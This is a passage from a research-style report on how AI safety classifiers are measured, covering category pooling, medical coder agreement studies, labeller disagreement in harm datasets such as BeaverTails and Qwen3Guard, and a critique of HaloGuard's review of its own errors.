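Tests of safety classifiers have the same problem with mixed groups, because recall for a broad category is also a weighted average. Suppose a test of "crime" has 900 fraud prompts and 100 human trafficking prompts. A classifier that catches 95% of the fraud and 40% of the trafficking has an overall recall of 89.5%. The low score for trafficking nearly disappears, just as the rare side effect did. In a test with equal numbers of both, the same classifier would score 67.5%.

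Sparse counts are also a problem when testing safety classifiers. Merging categories that have few test prompts makes the measured recall less uncertain, but the merged figure is informative only if the classifier performs about equally well on each of the original categories.

EMA's test for synonyms could help decide which harm categories to merge. If labelers often can't tell from a single message whether it is "harassment" or "bullying", an auditor loses little by counting the two together. Fraud and trafficking would fail this test because labelers could usually tell them apart, even though both are crimes.

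An auditor could also copy the FDA's approach of keeping the original codes and adding groups on top of them. A group for risks to children, for example, could draw on categories for sexual exploitation, self-harm and drugs. This only works if the narrow labels are available and reliable.

The comparison fails for the classifier's main task, because a classifier has to judge each message by itself, while a drug safety analyst compares rates across thousands of reports. A classifier can't wait for three similar requests before blocking one, and a request for help with trafficking doesn't become harder to recognize because many fraud requests arrived the same day. A classifier can still miss messages in narrow categories because scores are split or training examples are scarce, but not because few such messages come in.

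Errors also have different consequences in drug safety monitoring and in message classification. In the study by Haguinet and colleagues, roughly five out of six signals were false, which regulators can tolerate because a signal only leads to further review. If a classifier had the same precision, most of the messages it blocked would be harmless. A missed side effect may still produce a signal a few months later, when more reports have arrived, but a harmful message that the classifier misses has already reached the chatbot or the user.

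The medical methods fit better when an operator looks for trends. Suppose a company updates its chatbot and wants to know whether harmful replies about eating disorders have become more common. It could divide the percentage of such replies in the new version by the percentage in the old one, as in the PRR. If they rose from 0.1% to 0.6% of all replies, the ratio would be 6. But AILuminate's self-harm category also includes suicide, and if harmful replies about suicide stayed at 2% in both versions, the ratio for the whole category would be only 1.24. The company would need narrower labels to notice the change. It would also have to read some of the replies, because the new version might just use wording that the classifier flags more often.

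## How often do trained medical coders choose the same code?

Regrouping narrow terms, as the FDA does, works only if coders assign those terms consistently. Several research teams have tested coders' consistency with SNOMED CT by giving the same text to two or three coders. The coders chose exactly the same codes for 29% to 73% of the items, depending on the text, the instructions and what the researchers counted as a match.

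### One code or several

SNOMED CT has about 300,000 codes for diseases, procedures, body parts, substances and other things that clinicians record. Each code stands for a concept, and the concepts form hierarchies from broad to narrow.

Coders often have more than one correct way to record the same thing. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* gives the example of emergency keyhole surgery to remove the appendix. A coder can use the ready-made code "laparoscopic emergency appendectomy" (a precoordinated expression), or start with "laparoscopic appendectomy" and add the attribute "priority" with the value "emergency" (a postcoordinated expression). Software can detect that the two mean the same because SNOMED CT defines the ready-made code by those same parts.

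Combining codes lets a coder record ideas that have no code of their own, such as histamine intolerance. It also lets two coders who understand a text in the same way record it differently. Harm taxonomies that allow several labels per item create a similar choice, although labelers usually list the labels without stating how they relate.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Percentage agreement can mislead when most items belong in one category. Suppose two coders read 100 messages and each marks 10 as harmful:

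| | Second coder marks it | Second coder passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 5 | 5 |
| First coder passes it | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 messages, but they would agree on most of them even if they marked messages at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If each coder marked 10% of messages at random, both would mark a given message 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Expected agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is low because the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 messages that either marked. If each had marked 50 messages and they still agreed on 90, expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

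Real coders' ratings show similar gaps between percent agreement and kappa. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, two coders rated how well SNOMED CT concepts matched the categories of a disease classification. They gave the same rating 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.49 because both rated most of the matches "completely concordant".

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the coders' disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of coders and for items that some coders skipped. It can also count some disagreements as smaller than others, for example when two coders choose three codes each and have two in common. A common rule of thumb is that good agreement requires an alpha of at least 0.8.

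Two people picking at random from a list as long as SNOMED CT would almost never choose the same code, so *CUILESS2016* (Osborne, Neu and colleagues, 2018) reports plain percentages, without correcting for chance agreement. Safe-or-unsafe labels are closer to the example of the 100 messages, and the correction for them can be large.

### ASSESS CT and its 231 pieces of text

ASSESS CT was an EU-funded project that examined whether SNOMED CT could serve as a standard terminology across Europe. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) studied the project's two English-language annotators, who had medical training but didn't need experience with SNOMED CT. Both coded the same 20 samples from clinical records, each 400 to 600 characters long. They divided each sample into meaningful chunks, found the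 smallest set of codes for each chunk, and rated how fully the codes covered its meaning. Two coding experts, who could see the annotators' work, then wrote a reference version.

Alpha was 0.37 under the strict matching rule and 0.64 under the loose one. In *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples*, Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues (2019) explain that the strict rule compared both the codes and the coverage ratings, so annotators who chose the same code but rated its coverage differently counted as disagreeing. The loose rule compared only the codes.

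The two annotators chose exactly the same codes for 67 of the 231 chunks in the reference version, or 29%, even though alpha was 0.64. Both matched the reference codes on 50 of those chunks (21.6% of the total), and neither did on the other 17. Of the remaining 164 chunks, one annotator matched the reference on 89 and neither did on 75. The alpha is higher partly because its calculation also counted overlap between sets of codes.

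The 2018 team then compared each annotator with the reference and assigned one or more causes to every difference:

| Cause | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | One annotator read "MVT qd", a daily combination of three cancer drugs, as a multivitamin |
| Gaps in the guidelines | 38 | "Blood pressure" could be a finding or an observable entity |
| Structure of SNOMED CT | 22 | "Former smoker" could be "ex-smoker", or "smoker" plus "in the past" |
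| Similar wording of terms | 22 | "Worried" has the synonym "anxious cognitions", which resembles "anxiety" |
| Language of the text | 9 | "The artery" referred to an artery that the sentence had named only as "the internal iliac" |

Human issues made up 63% of the 247 assigned causes. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to carelessness, such as typing and copying errors. But they didn't ask the annotators why they chose a code, and they acknowledge that they couldn't divide the human issues category further without guessing. The category also includes some problems with the search tool. For example, the annotators could find "chronic intractable pain" only by typing a wildcard character before "intractable pain", which they sometimes forgot to do.

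Some of these human errors also depended on the terminology. For a qualitative drug screening of urine, one annotator combined codes for "qualitative", "drug screening test" and "urine specimen", although SNOMED CT has a single code for urine drug screening. This was the annotator's mistake, because the guidelines called for the fewest codes possible, but it could happen only because SNOMED CT allows both the single code and the combination.

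Professional coders did little better, so inexperience can't fully explain the low agreement. For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (2007), Andrews, Richesson and Krischer gave three commercial coding companies the same 319 question-and-answer pairs from research forms on rare diseases. All three companies chose the same core concept for 33% of the pairs. According to Osborne and colleagues, the two companies that agreed most often matched on 44%, even though the comparison ignored differences in modifiers.

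Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Chiang and colleagues, in which three physicians coded with two different browsers (programs for finding codes). All three agreed on 44% of the concepts with one browser and 53% with the other. The physicians and the terminology were the same both times, so the browser probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Diagnosis lists from a rheumatology clinic

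Agreement was much higher in a recent British test with a narrower task. For *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (2025), Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues took the diagnosis lists from 100 letters written at a hospital's rheumatology department. Two practicing rheumatologists coded the lists line by line, and both coded 291 of the lines. The researchers compared only the codes for clinical findings, such as diseases and symptoms, and ignored modifiers like "right" or "previous".

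They also measured how far apart different codes were in the hierarchy. "Shoulder tendinitis", for example, is two steps below "disorder of tendon of shoulder region". When a line had several codes, they paired each one with the closest code in the other coder's set and averaged the distances.

| | Exact match | Within one step | Within two steps | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
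| Single finding | 82% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Multiple findings | 8% | 17% | 42% | 75% |

Lines with several findings give coders more chances to differ, but that alone wouldn't reduce exact matches from 82% to 8%. If two coders had an independent 82% chance of matching on each finding, they would match on both of two findings 67% of the time and on all of three 55% of the time. Part of the gap comes from how Del-Pinto and colleagues sorted the lines. They counted a line as a single finding only if both coders gave it one code. If one coder gave "anxiety" and the other gave "anxiety" and "depression", the line couldn't be an exact match, and they left it out of the single-finding group.

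Only about one line in eight had multiple findings, so those lines had little effect on the overall agreement of 73%. Agreement would probably be lower on text with more complicated sentences. The ASSESS CT annotators had to decide where each chunk began and ended, and they coded procedures, body parts and qualifiers as well as diagnoses. The two rheumatologists also shared a specialty. These differences could easily explain why the rheumatologists matched on 73% of items and the ASSESS CT pair on 29%, even though both pairs used SNOMED CT.

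### One step away from colitis

Even a one-step difference, let alone three, can lose the main point of a diagnosis. One of the rheumatologists coded "mild colitis" as "disorder of colon", the concept directly above "colitis". A panel of clinicians rated this code not acceptable because it was too broad. Colitis is inflammation of the colon, whereas a disorder of the colon could also be a polyp or cancer. A search of the records for colitis would miss this patient.

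The panel rated codes for 102 diagnoses as good, acceptable or not acceptable. It rated 98% of the two coders' codes at least acceptable, although both coders sat on the panel. Codes further from the agreed answer tended to get worse ratings, but distance did not reliably predict the rating of an individual code. When the results included codes from an automated coding program, 60% of the few unacceptable codes were within three steps of the agreed answer, while 31% of those rated only acceptable were more than three steps away.

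Distance between codes in a hierarchy is unreliable, partly because steps differ in size and near-synonyms can be in different branches. Osborne and colleagues measured similarity by how many broader concepts two codes share. When one annotator coded "redness" as "erythema", the medical word for reddened skin, and the other as "redness", the similarity score was only 0.22 out of 1.

The seriousness of an error also depends on how the record is used. "Disorder of colon" would be good enough for counting patients with any digestive disease. In a safety classifier like HaloGuard, confusing two closely related labels can be the most serious error, because a safe and an unsafe label can belong to the same policy.

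### Training and shared code suggestions

One remedy is to show coders how others have coded similar text. Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018), in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, tried this with six final-year medical students at the University of Münster. The students used the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 3 million concepts from SNOMED CT, MedDRA and other vocabularies. Three students coded free-text criteria for joining clinical trials, and the other three coded structured hospital forms.

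After a 15-minute introduction, the students coded a first set of forms without help. They then had an hour of training on coding principles and on a tool that suggests codes from more than 300,000 items that medical experts had already coded. Finally, they coded a second set of forms on similar diseases. The table gives alpha, with the number of items in brackets.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
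| Free-text criteria, all items | 0.19 (142) | 0.43 (150) |
| Items with one code from each student | 0.64 (20) | 0.78 (67) |
| Items with several codes | 0.12 (122) | 0.16 (83) |
| Structured forms, all items | 0.50 (159) | 0.62 (151) |
| Items with one code from each student | 0.72 (102) | 0.76 (116) |
| Items with several codes | 0.12 (57) | 0.15 (33) |

Agreement rose in both groups, and coding didn't take longer. Most of the gain on free text seems to have come from students using single codes more often. The share of items to which every student assigned a single code rose from 14% to 45%, while agreement on items with several codes hardly changed. Before the training, for instance, one student used a combination of codes for "written informed consent". Afterwards, all three used the suggested code "informed consent" for nearly the same phrase. That code omits "written", so some of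 the gain in consistency came with a loss of detail.

The study had no control group, and the students coded different forms before and after, so practice or easier forms may explain some of the improvement. Varghese and colleagues didn't test the training and the tool separately. They also didn't check whether the codes were correct, and a suggestion tool can lead everyone to the same wrong code. The result is still encouraging for developers of harm taxonomies, who could show labelers past decisions on similar messages. But even with the training and the tool, alpha stayed well below 0.8 in both groups.

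### Computing whether different codes mean the same thing

Software might be able to recognize when coders have recorded the same meaning in different ways. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding*, tested this on the work of the three coding companies. They used a program that rewrites SNOMED CT expressions in a standard form, so that equivalent expressions should come out the same. They compared each of the three pairs of companies on 319 items, for a total of 957 comparisons.

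The two companies that agreed most often had equivalent codings for only 33% of the items. For each pair of companies, the program could relate about half of the codings, mostly because one was broader than the other. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the program didn't make the data comparable enough, and they suggest clearer and perhaps simpler coding rules.

The method works for the emergency appendectomy because SNOMED CT defines that code fully, but many other codes lack full definitions. "Ex-smoker", for example, has no attribute that places the smoking in the past, so a program can't connect it to "smoker" plus "in the past". Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement in the ASSESS CT data that logical reasoning could resolve.

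Annotators can sometimes recognize when different codes mean the same thing. In a study by Osborne and colleagues, two annotators coded 1,929 phrases from hospital discharge summaries. Earlier annotators had failed to match any of these phrases to a single code. The two annotators chose identical codes for 52.4% of them. They then reviewed the rest together and judged that some of the differing codes had the same meaning, which raised agreement to 71.6%. By their own judgment, about 40% of their disagreements were therefore differences in expression, though they may have been generous in judging their own work.

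For safety classifiers, differing codes matter mainly when an auditor compares results for individual harms, since every harm category leads to the same verdict.

### How much of the disagreement comes from granularity?

None of these studies isolates the effect of granularity, because none gave coders the same text with a coarse and a fine version of one terminology. In the ASSESS CT counts, the best available breakdown of why coders disagreed, 63% of the assigned causes were human issues, 18% were the structure or wording of SNOMED CT, 15% were gaps in the guidelines, and 4% were the language of the text.

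The 18% is not the share due to granularity, because it includes duplicate ways of recording one idea and terms with confusingly similar names, which a coarse terminology could also have. It also includes a case where SNOMED CT was too coarse to have a code for classic Hodgkin lymphoma, so annotators had to choose between the broader disease and a guess at a subtype. But some of the human errors, like the one with the urine test, were possible only because the terminology offered so many options.

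ASSESS CT also provides a rough test of vocabulary size. The annotators coded the same texts a second time using other vocabularies, and the 2019 paper reports both results. Coverage is how much of the text the annotators thought the codes fully represented, and alpha measures agreement on the codes alone.

| Language | SNOMED CT: coverage | SNOMED CT: alpha | Other vocabularies: coverage | Other vocabularies: alpha |
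|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 0.64 | 88% | 0.64 |
| Swedish | 87% | 0.55 | 59% | 0.74 |
| Dutch | 43% | 0.55 | 60% | 0.70 |
| French | 45% | 0.40 | 64% | 0.57 |

In English, the other vocabularies had seven times as many concepts as the SNOMED CT set, yet agreement was the same, so more concepts don't necessarily mean more disagreement. But the English annotators used about the same number of different codes in each case (1,069 and 1,056), so most of the extra concepts were never used. In the other three languages, agreement was higher with the other vocabularies, whether they covered more or less of the text than SNOMED CT.

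Agreement depends more clearly on the level at which researchers compare codes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, cite a study by Eisele and colleagues of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases. Alpha was 0.672 for four-character codes and 0.251 for all characters. Coders may agree fairly well on the general condition while disagreeing about the details. This supports combining narrow codes into broader ones before analysis, but doesn't show how well the coders would agree if they had only broad codes to choose from.

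Disagreement is most consistently linked to the need to combine codes. The link appears in the British diagnosis lists, the Münster study, and an exam that Zhang and colleagues gave to hospital coders in China after two days of ICD-11 training. Among 58 coders, each from a different hospital, alpha was 0.85 on the seven cases that needed no combination and 0.76 on the 18 that did. Accuracy was 92% for the main code alone and 83% for the full answer. When coders combined codes incorrectly, they had usually left out a required part.

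Cases that need several codes may also be harder in other ways, so the combinations may not cause all of this disagreement. Still, the gap was much smaller in the Chinese exam than in the other two studies. It may have helped that ICD-11 makes some combinations mandatory and that the coders had just learned the rules. Developers who let labelers give a message several harm categories could likewise specify when a second label is required.

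## How do disagreements over harm labels affect classifiers and their measured errors?

Labelers disagree about whether a message is harmful and which category it belongs to. Developers use their labels to train and test classifiers. A wrong or debatable label in the training data can cause a classifier to make mistakes, and one in the test data can make a correct classification count as an error.

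### One request under four conventions

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected labels for chatbot answers to provocative questions. In one exchange, a user asks for detailed instructions for finding chop shops (garages that strip stolen cars for parts) in Los Angeles, including whom to contact. The chatbot suggests contacting the police and the motor vehicle department, and asking at junkyards and towing companies. BeaverTails labels the exchange "safe". *CourtGuard* (2026) rechecks some BeaverTails labels against the MLCommons hazards and changes this one to "unsafe" because the answer gives practical help with finding places that deal in stolen cars.

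Either label can be right, depending on the coding conventions:

| Convention | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or intent | The subject is a criminal trade: unsafe | The user may be looking for their own stolen car: safe |
| Prompt alone or with its response | The user wants contacts in that trade: unsafe | The chatbot sends the user to the police: safe |
| One label or several | Theft | Theft and organized crime |
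| Severity line | Any practical help counts: unsafe | Only help that makes a crime much easier counts: safe |

Labelers can see a prompt's topic, but they have to guess at its intent. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write their guess in one sentence and then choose a harm label. Their dataset, AIMS, has 1,275 borderline prompts from WildGuardMix, each of which an earlier classifier had given a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Classifiers trained to write the intent before the label did clearly better than those trained to give only the label.

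For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues judged each question and answer together, so a harmful question with a good answer could be labeled safe. The Aegis 2.0 annotators also labeled whole dialogues, but they could label a dialogue unsafe because of a harmful question even if the chatbot refused to answer. The same refusal could therefore count as safe in BeaverTails and as part of an unsafe dialogue in Aegis 2.0. To get separate labels for the Aegis 2.0 replies, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on every reply in an unsafe dialogue. Training on those votes instead of the dialogue labels made their classifier substantially better at judging replies.

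BeaverTails allows several labels per item, and its hate speech and discrimination labels often occur together (correlation 0.41). Developers who allow only one label per item need a rule for choosing among those that apply. Abdelnasser and colleagues, for example, rank child exploitation above other sex crimes, and both above general sexual content.

Harsh and colleagues tested how the cutoff for calling an item unsafe affects a classifier's measured errors. Most of their test items came with a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and they tried several cutoffs. When they raised the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of items labeled unsafe fell from 91% to 25%. Qwen Guard's verdicts stayed the same, but its recall rose from 71% to 92%, because the remaining unsafe items were more blatant, and its precision fell from 97% to 34%.

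### How often labelers agree

The table shows agreement between labelers for six datasets. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the WildGuard classifier's test set of 1,725 prompts with responses. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) covers the written reasoning of models that work with images and text. SalamahBench is the Arabic benchmark by Abdelnasser and colleagues. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two labelers.

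| Dataset | Who labeled | Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | More than 70 crowdworkers | Safe or unsafe (from 14 categories) | 81.7% |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | Three annotators per item | Harmful or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | Three annotators per item | Harmful or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 annotators, at least three per item | Safe, Needs Caution or a risk category (12 core categories) | About 74% |
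| GuardTrace-VL | Three experts | Three severity levels | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 |
| SalamahBench, prompts | Two experts | Harmful or not | 94.4%, kappa 0.82 |
| SalamahBench, prompts | The same two | 12 labels | 91.0%, kappa 0.89 |
| SalamahBench, responses | Two experts | Safe or unsafe | 85.8%, kappa 0.71 |
| SalamahBench, responses | The same two | Three levels | 78.1%, kappa 0.60 |
| AIMS | Annotators who labeled the same prompts | Safe or harmful (from four levels) | Kappa 0.55 |

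In SalamahBench, the two experts gave different final labels to 45 of 500 prompts. They disagreed about whether the prompt was harmful in 28 cases and only about its category in 17. Assigning categories therefore added fewer disagreements than judging harm did. But both experts were shown the same suggested category and only had to accept or reject it, and they would probably have disagreed more if each had picked from a list.

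The kappa for these prompts rose from 0.82 with two labels to 0.89 with 12, even though the experts agreed on fewer prompts. By these figures, chance alone would produce 69% agreement on two labels but only 20% on 12, so the 91% agreement on 12 labels exceeds chance by more. On the responses, both kappa and the rate of agreement fell. A third level raised the number of disagreements from 204 to 315 out of 1,440.

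Comparisons between datasets are much less informative. BeaverTails' 81.7% is raw percentage agreement, while WildGuardTest's 0.55 is a kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. If each BeaverTails crowdworker marked about 55% of items unsafe, the same share as in the whole dataset, 81.7% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.63.

Datasets also differ in difficulty. Ferrao and colleagues chose borderline prompts, and the 0.74 for GuardTrace-VL comes only from items whose three first votes conflicted. GuardTrace-VL's three experts had also practiced on 50 samples and discussed their differences until they reached consensus. Hard prompts may therefore lower kappa, and training labelers together may raise it.

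Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every item gets the same label. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) reports how often five judges agreed on whether a prompt asks for working malicious code or only for security knowledge. For 320 prompts from one source, all five judges chose "code" every time, and the reported kappa is 1. For 473 prompts from another source, most judges chose "code" every time, but the kappa is −0.001. Two or three dissenting votes out of 2,365 could produce that figure. Because of this problem with kappa, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports the percentage of matching labels.

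Using models as labelers doesn't remove the disagreement. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, but neither exceeded 0.48 with a third automated judge. Averages over many samples still showed broadly the same trends whichever judge did the labeling.

### A perfect classifier with an F1 of 88%

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful, and the labelers get 5% of each kind wrong:

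| | Labeled harmful | Labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Actually harmful | 190 | 10 |
| Actually harmless | 40 | 760 |

A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 200 harmful prompts, but the labelers marked 230 prompts as harmful, including only 190 of those 200. Measured against their labels, the classifier's precision is 95% (190/200), its recall is 83% (190/230), and its F1 is 88%.

Recall suffers more because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones four to one, and 5% of a larger group is a larger number of wrong labels. If h is the share of prompts that are harmful and e is the error rate, a perfect classifier's apparent scores are:

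precision = 1 − e

recall = h(1 − e) / [h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e]

With only 20 harmful prompts in 1,000, apparent precision is still 95%, but apparent recall falls to 28%. Tests with few harmful items therefore need especially accurate labels on the harmless ones.

An imperfect classifier can outscore a perfect one if the labelers' mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose they mark every joke about a nationality as harmful, including affectionate ones. A classifier trained on other prompts labeled by the same people will learn to flag all such jokes, and the test will count those flags as correct.

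Real labels can be much less certain than in this example. When Ferrao and colleagues relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, the new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts. These prompts were unusually hard, so the 28% disagreement isn't an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset. The new labels aren't a reliable answer key either, because agreement between the annotators had a kappa of only 0.55.

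Wrong labels may do less damage in training data than in a test, because a classifier learns from many examples and random mistakes partly cancel out. In one estimate, from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), correcting training labels with help from a larger model raised the average F1 of Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter classifier by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The Qwen team attributes the gain to removing mistakes, but the corrected labels may also have been more consistent about borderline cases.

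### HaloGuard's review of its own errors

Astroware suspected that many of HaloGuard's apparent errors were really errors in the benchmarks. It reviewed 1,420 cases from two rounds of English testing in which HaloGuard's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. Reviewers compared each prompt with Astroware's own written policy and chose one of three explanations:

| Explanation | Cases | Share |
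|---|---|---|
| The benchmark label was wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| HaloGuard was wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| The policy didn't settle the case | 41 | 2.9% |

The reviewers blamed the benchmark's labels for 77% of HaloGuard's apparent misses but only 3% of its apparent false alarms. These percentages imply they examined about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. The prompts they considered wrongly labeled harmful included requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", a joke about men and a plan for world domination.

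Astroware then recalculated the scores, changing only the labels that its reviewers had judged wrong:

| | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, original labels | 90.9% | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| Smaller model, corrected labels | 95.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Larger model, original labels | 92.1% | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Larger model, corrected labels | 95.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% |

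Elsewhere, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives different uncorrected rates for the larger model: 4.7% for flagged harmless prompts and 7.7% for missed harmful ones.

The benchmark labelers may have been too strict about some prompts, and to its credit, Astroware accepted nearly all of the false alarms as real errors. But the developers were judging their own model, and the report doesn't name the reviewers. Independent reviewers who couldn't see HaloGuard's verdicts might have reached a different count.

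The choice of cases to review also favored HaloGuard. Astroware calls the corrected figures conservative because its reviewers didn't examine every failure. But they also didn't examine any prompt on which HaloGuard and the benchmark agreed. In the example above, ten harmful prompts were labeled "harmless". A classifier that passed five of them would be credited with five correct verdicts, and reviewers who checked only its failures would miss those mistakes. A fairer review would include a random sample of the apparent successes.

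Some of the 731 cases may reflect different policies rather than mistakes. HaloGuard looks for requests for dangerous or illegal help, so it treats a bare insult to the chatbot as harmless. A benchmark about toxic conversation could reasonably label the same insult harmful.

The examples in *CourtGuard* have the same problem. Some of its corrections to BeaverTails are hard to dispute. The original labelers marked a realistic bomb threat as safe, and a description of foxglove, a toxic garden plant, as unsafe. But *CourtGuard* also changes the label of an invented news story about a corrupt member of Congress from safe to unsafe, because MLCommons prohibits defamation. BeaverTails has no defamation category, so the labelers may have correctly applied the rules they were given.

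The corrected scores don't help rank classifiers either, because Astroware published them only for HaloGuard. Other classifiers' scores would presumably also rise after a review of their failures.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard has a label for cases on which policies might reasonably differ. It marks content "unsafe" if most applications would consider it harmful, and "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

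The Qwen team had few examples of controversial content, so it used disagreement between models to find more. It split its training data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labeled the half it wasn't trained on, and the team marked an item "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The label therefore identifies items near the border between safe and unsafe, which may raise real questions of values or may just be unclear.

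Like Harsh and colleagues, the team scored the classifier twice, counting "controversial" as safe once and as unsafe once. The table gives the largest version's F1 scores on seven prompt benchmarks.

| Benchmark | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
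| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The strict reading scores 15.4 points higher than the other reading on Aegis and 12.5 points lower on OpenAI Moderation. The Qwen team says this is because the Aegis labelers followed a stricter policy than OpenAI's. The two readings have almost the same average score, so neither is better overall.

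Taking the better reading for each benchmark raises the average to 90.0, the figure the Qwen team reports. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses only the strict reading in its comparison. Under the lenient reading, Qwen3Guard would score 82.8 on ToxicChat, and the larger HaloGuard's lead over its best rival there would shrink from 8.9 points to 1.7. The 90.0 is somewhat generous because it depends on choosing a reading after seeing the results. But the strict average is unfair to Qwen3Guard, since an operator with a lenient policy would use the lenient reading.

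The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label. It scored 70.2 on OpenAI Moderation and 86.1 on Aegis, while the version with the label scored 80.2 and 90.9, using whichever reading of the label scored higher on each benchmark. Part of that advantage comes from taking the higher of two scores. The two-label version might have closed some of the gap if the team had also adjusted its threshold for each benchmark.

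The choice of reading matters less for responses, where the largest gap on the English benchmarks was 6.3 points, compared with 15.4 on the prompt benchmarks. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmark designers allow a borderline prompt because they expect the chatbot to answer it safely, while others prefer to stop it before the chatbot sees it. People labeling responses can read the chatbot's answer, so they have less to guess about.

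### Should a dataset keep the disagreement?

Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote or by asking another person to decide. That works well if one labeler misread the prompt, but less well if the labelers have different values. Abdelnasser and colleagues note that some material in an Arabic safety dataset is sensitive in one region and harmless in another. Suppose two labelers from one country see nothing wrong with a joke about religion, and a third from another country finds it hateful. The majority label is "safe", but it would have been "unsafe" if two of the three labelers had come from the second country.

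Some datasets preserve disagreements by keeping every labeler's answer. The larger version of BeaverTails has an average of 3.3 labels for each of its 99,734 question-and-answer pairs. AIMS keeps the separate answers for 225 prompts that more than one person labeled. Most of the AIMS disagreements were between neighboring levels on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", which suggests uncertainty or different thresholds for severity more than opposing values.

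Separate labels don't reveal why people disagreed. If values are the cause, labelers should give the same answer when they see the prompt again weeks later, and people with similar backgrounds should tend to agree. Disagreement caused by careless mistakes should show neither pattern. The agreement figures for BeaverTails and AIMS don't measure either pattern, so they are weak evidence about how much disagreement comes from values.

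Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that disagreement indicates intermediate risk. They labeled requests and responses with three safety classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, which has three possible answers. They sorted the 12 possible combinations of answers into five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core". An item could reach either end of the scale only if all three classifiers agreed.

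People then compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one or called a tie. When the items were two or more levels apart, people picked the higher-level item 80% of the time and the lower-level one 6%. When the items were one level apart, the figures were 62% and 16%. A majority vote would have hidden these differences. But the disagreement was between models, so the experiment can't show whether people's values differ.

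Operators can choose a clear rule for blocking prompts without discarding disagreement among labelers. A classifier could learn to predict what share of labelers would call a prompt harmful, and each operator could set the share at which to block. If the predicted share is 30%, a children's service that blocks at 20% would stop the prompt, and a service for novelists that blocks at 60% would let it through. These thresholds would give operators the clear instruction that Harsh and colleagues say a third label lacks, since a deployed system must either block content or allow it.

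Percentages can still hide a minority's view. If a slur targets a group that makes up 10% of the labelers, and only they recognize it, neither service would block it. To catch it, a developer would need to know which labelers objected as well as how many.

Some systems also have options between blocking and allowing. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose among allowing content, warning the user, sending the case for review and refusing. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 items. Only 518 of their 4,032 disagreements were between a warning and a review. In the other 3,514, at least one annotator chose to allow or refuse the content.

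## Can auditors compare classifiers that use different taxonomies?

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two safety classifiers is better at catching insults. One has a harassment category, and the closest category in the other is defamation. To compare them by category, the auditor needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Comparing only safe-or-unsafe verdicts avoids the need for a crosswalk, but the verdicts still depend on each classifier's own list of harms.

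### Making a crosswalk

To make a crosswalk, the auditor reads the full definition of each category in the classifier's taxonomy and looks for categories in the test's taxonomy that cover the same content. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, did this for 13 classifiers and RabakBench, their benchmark of harmful and harmless text from Singapore. Their crosswalk includes all four kinds of match that an auditor is likely to meet:

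| Match | Classifier's category | RabakBench category | Problem for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Amazon Bedrock: insults | Insults | The definitions may still differ in detail |
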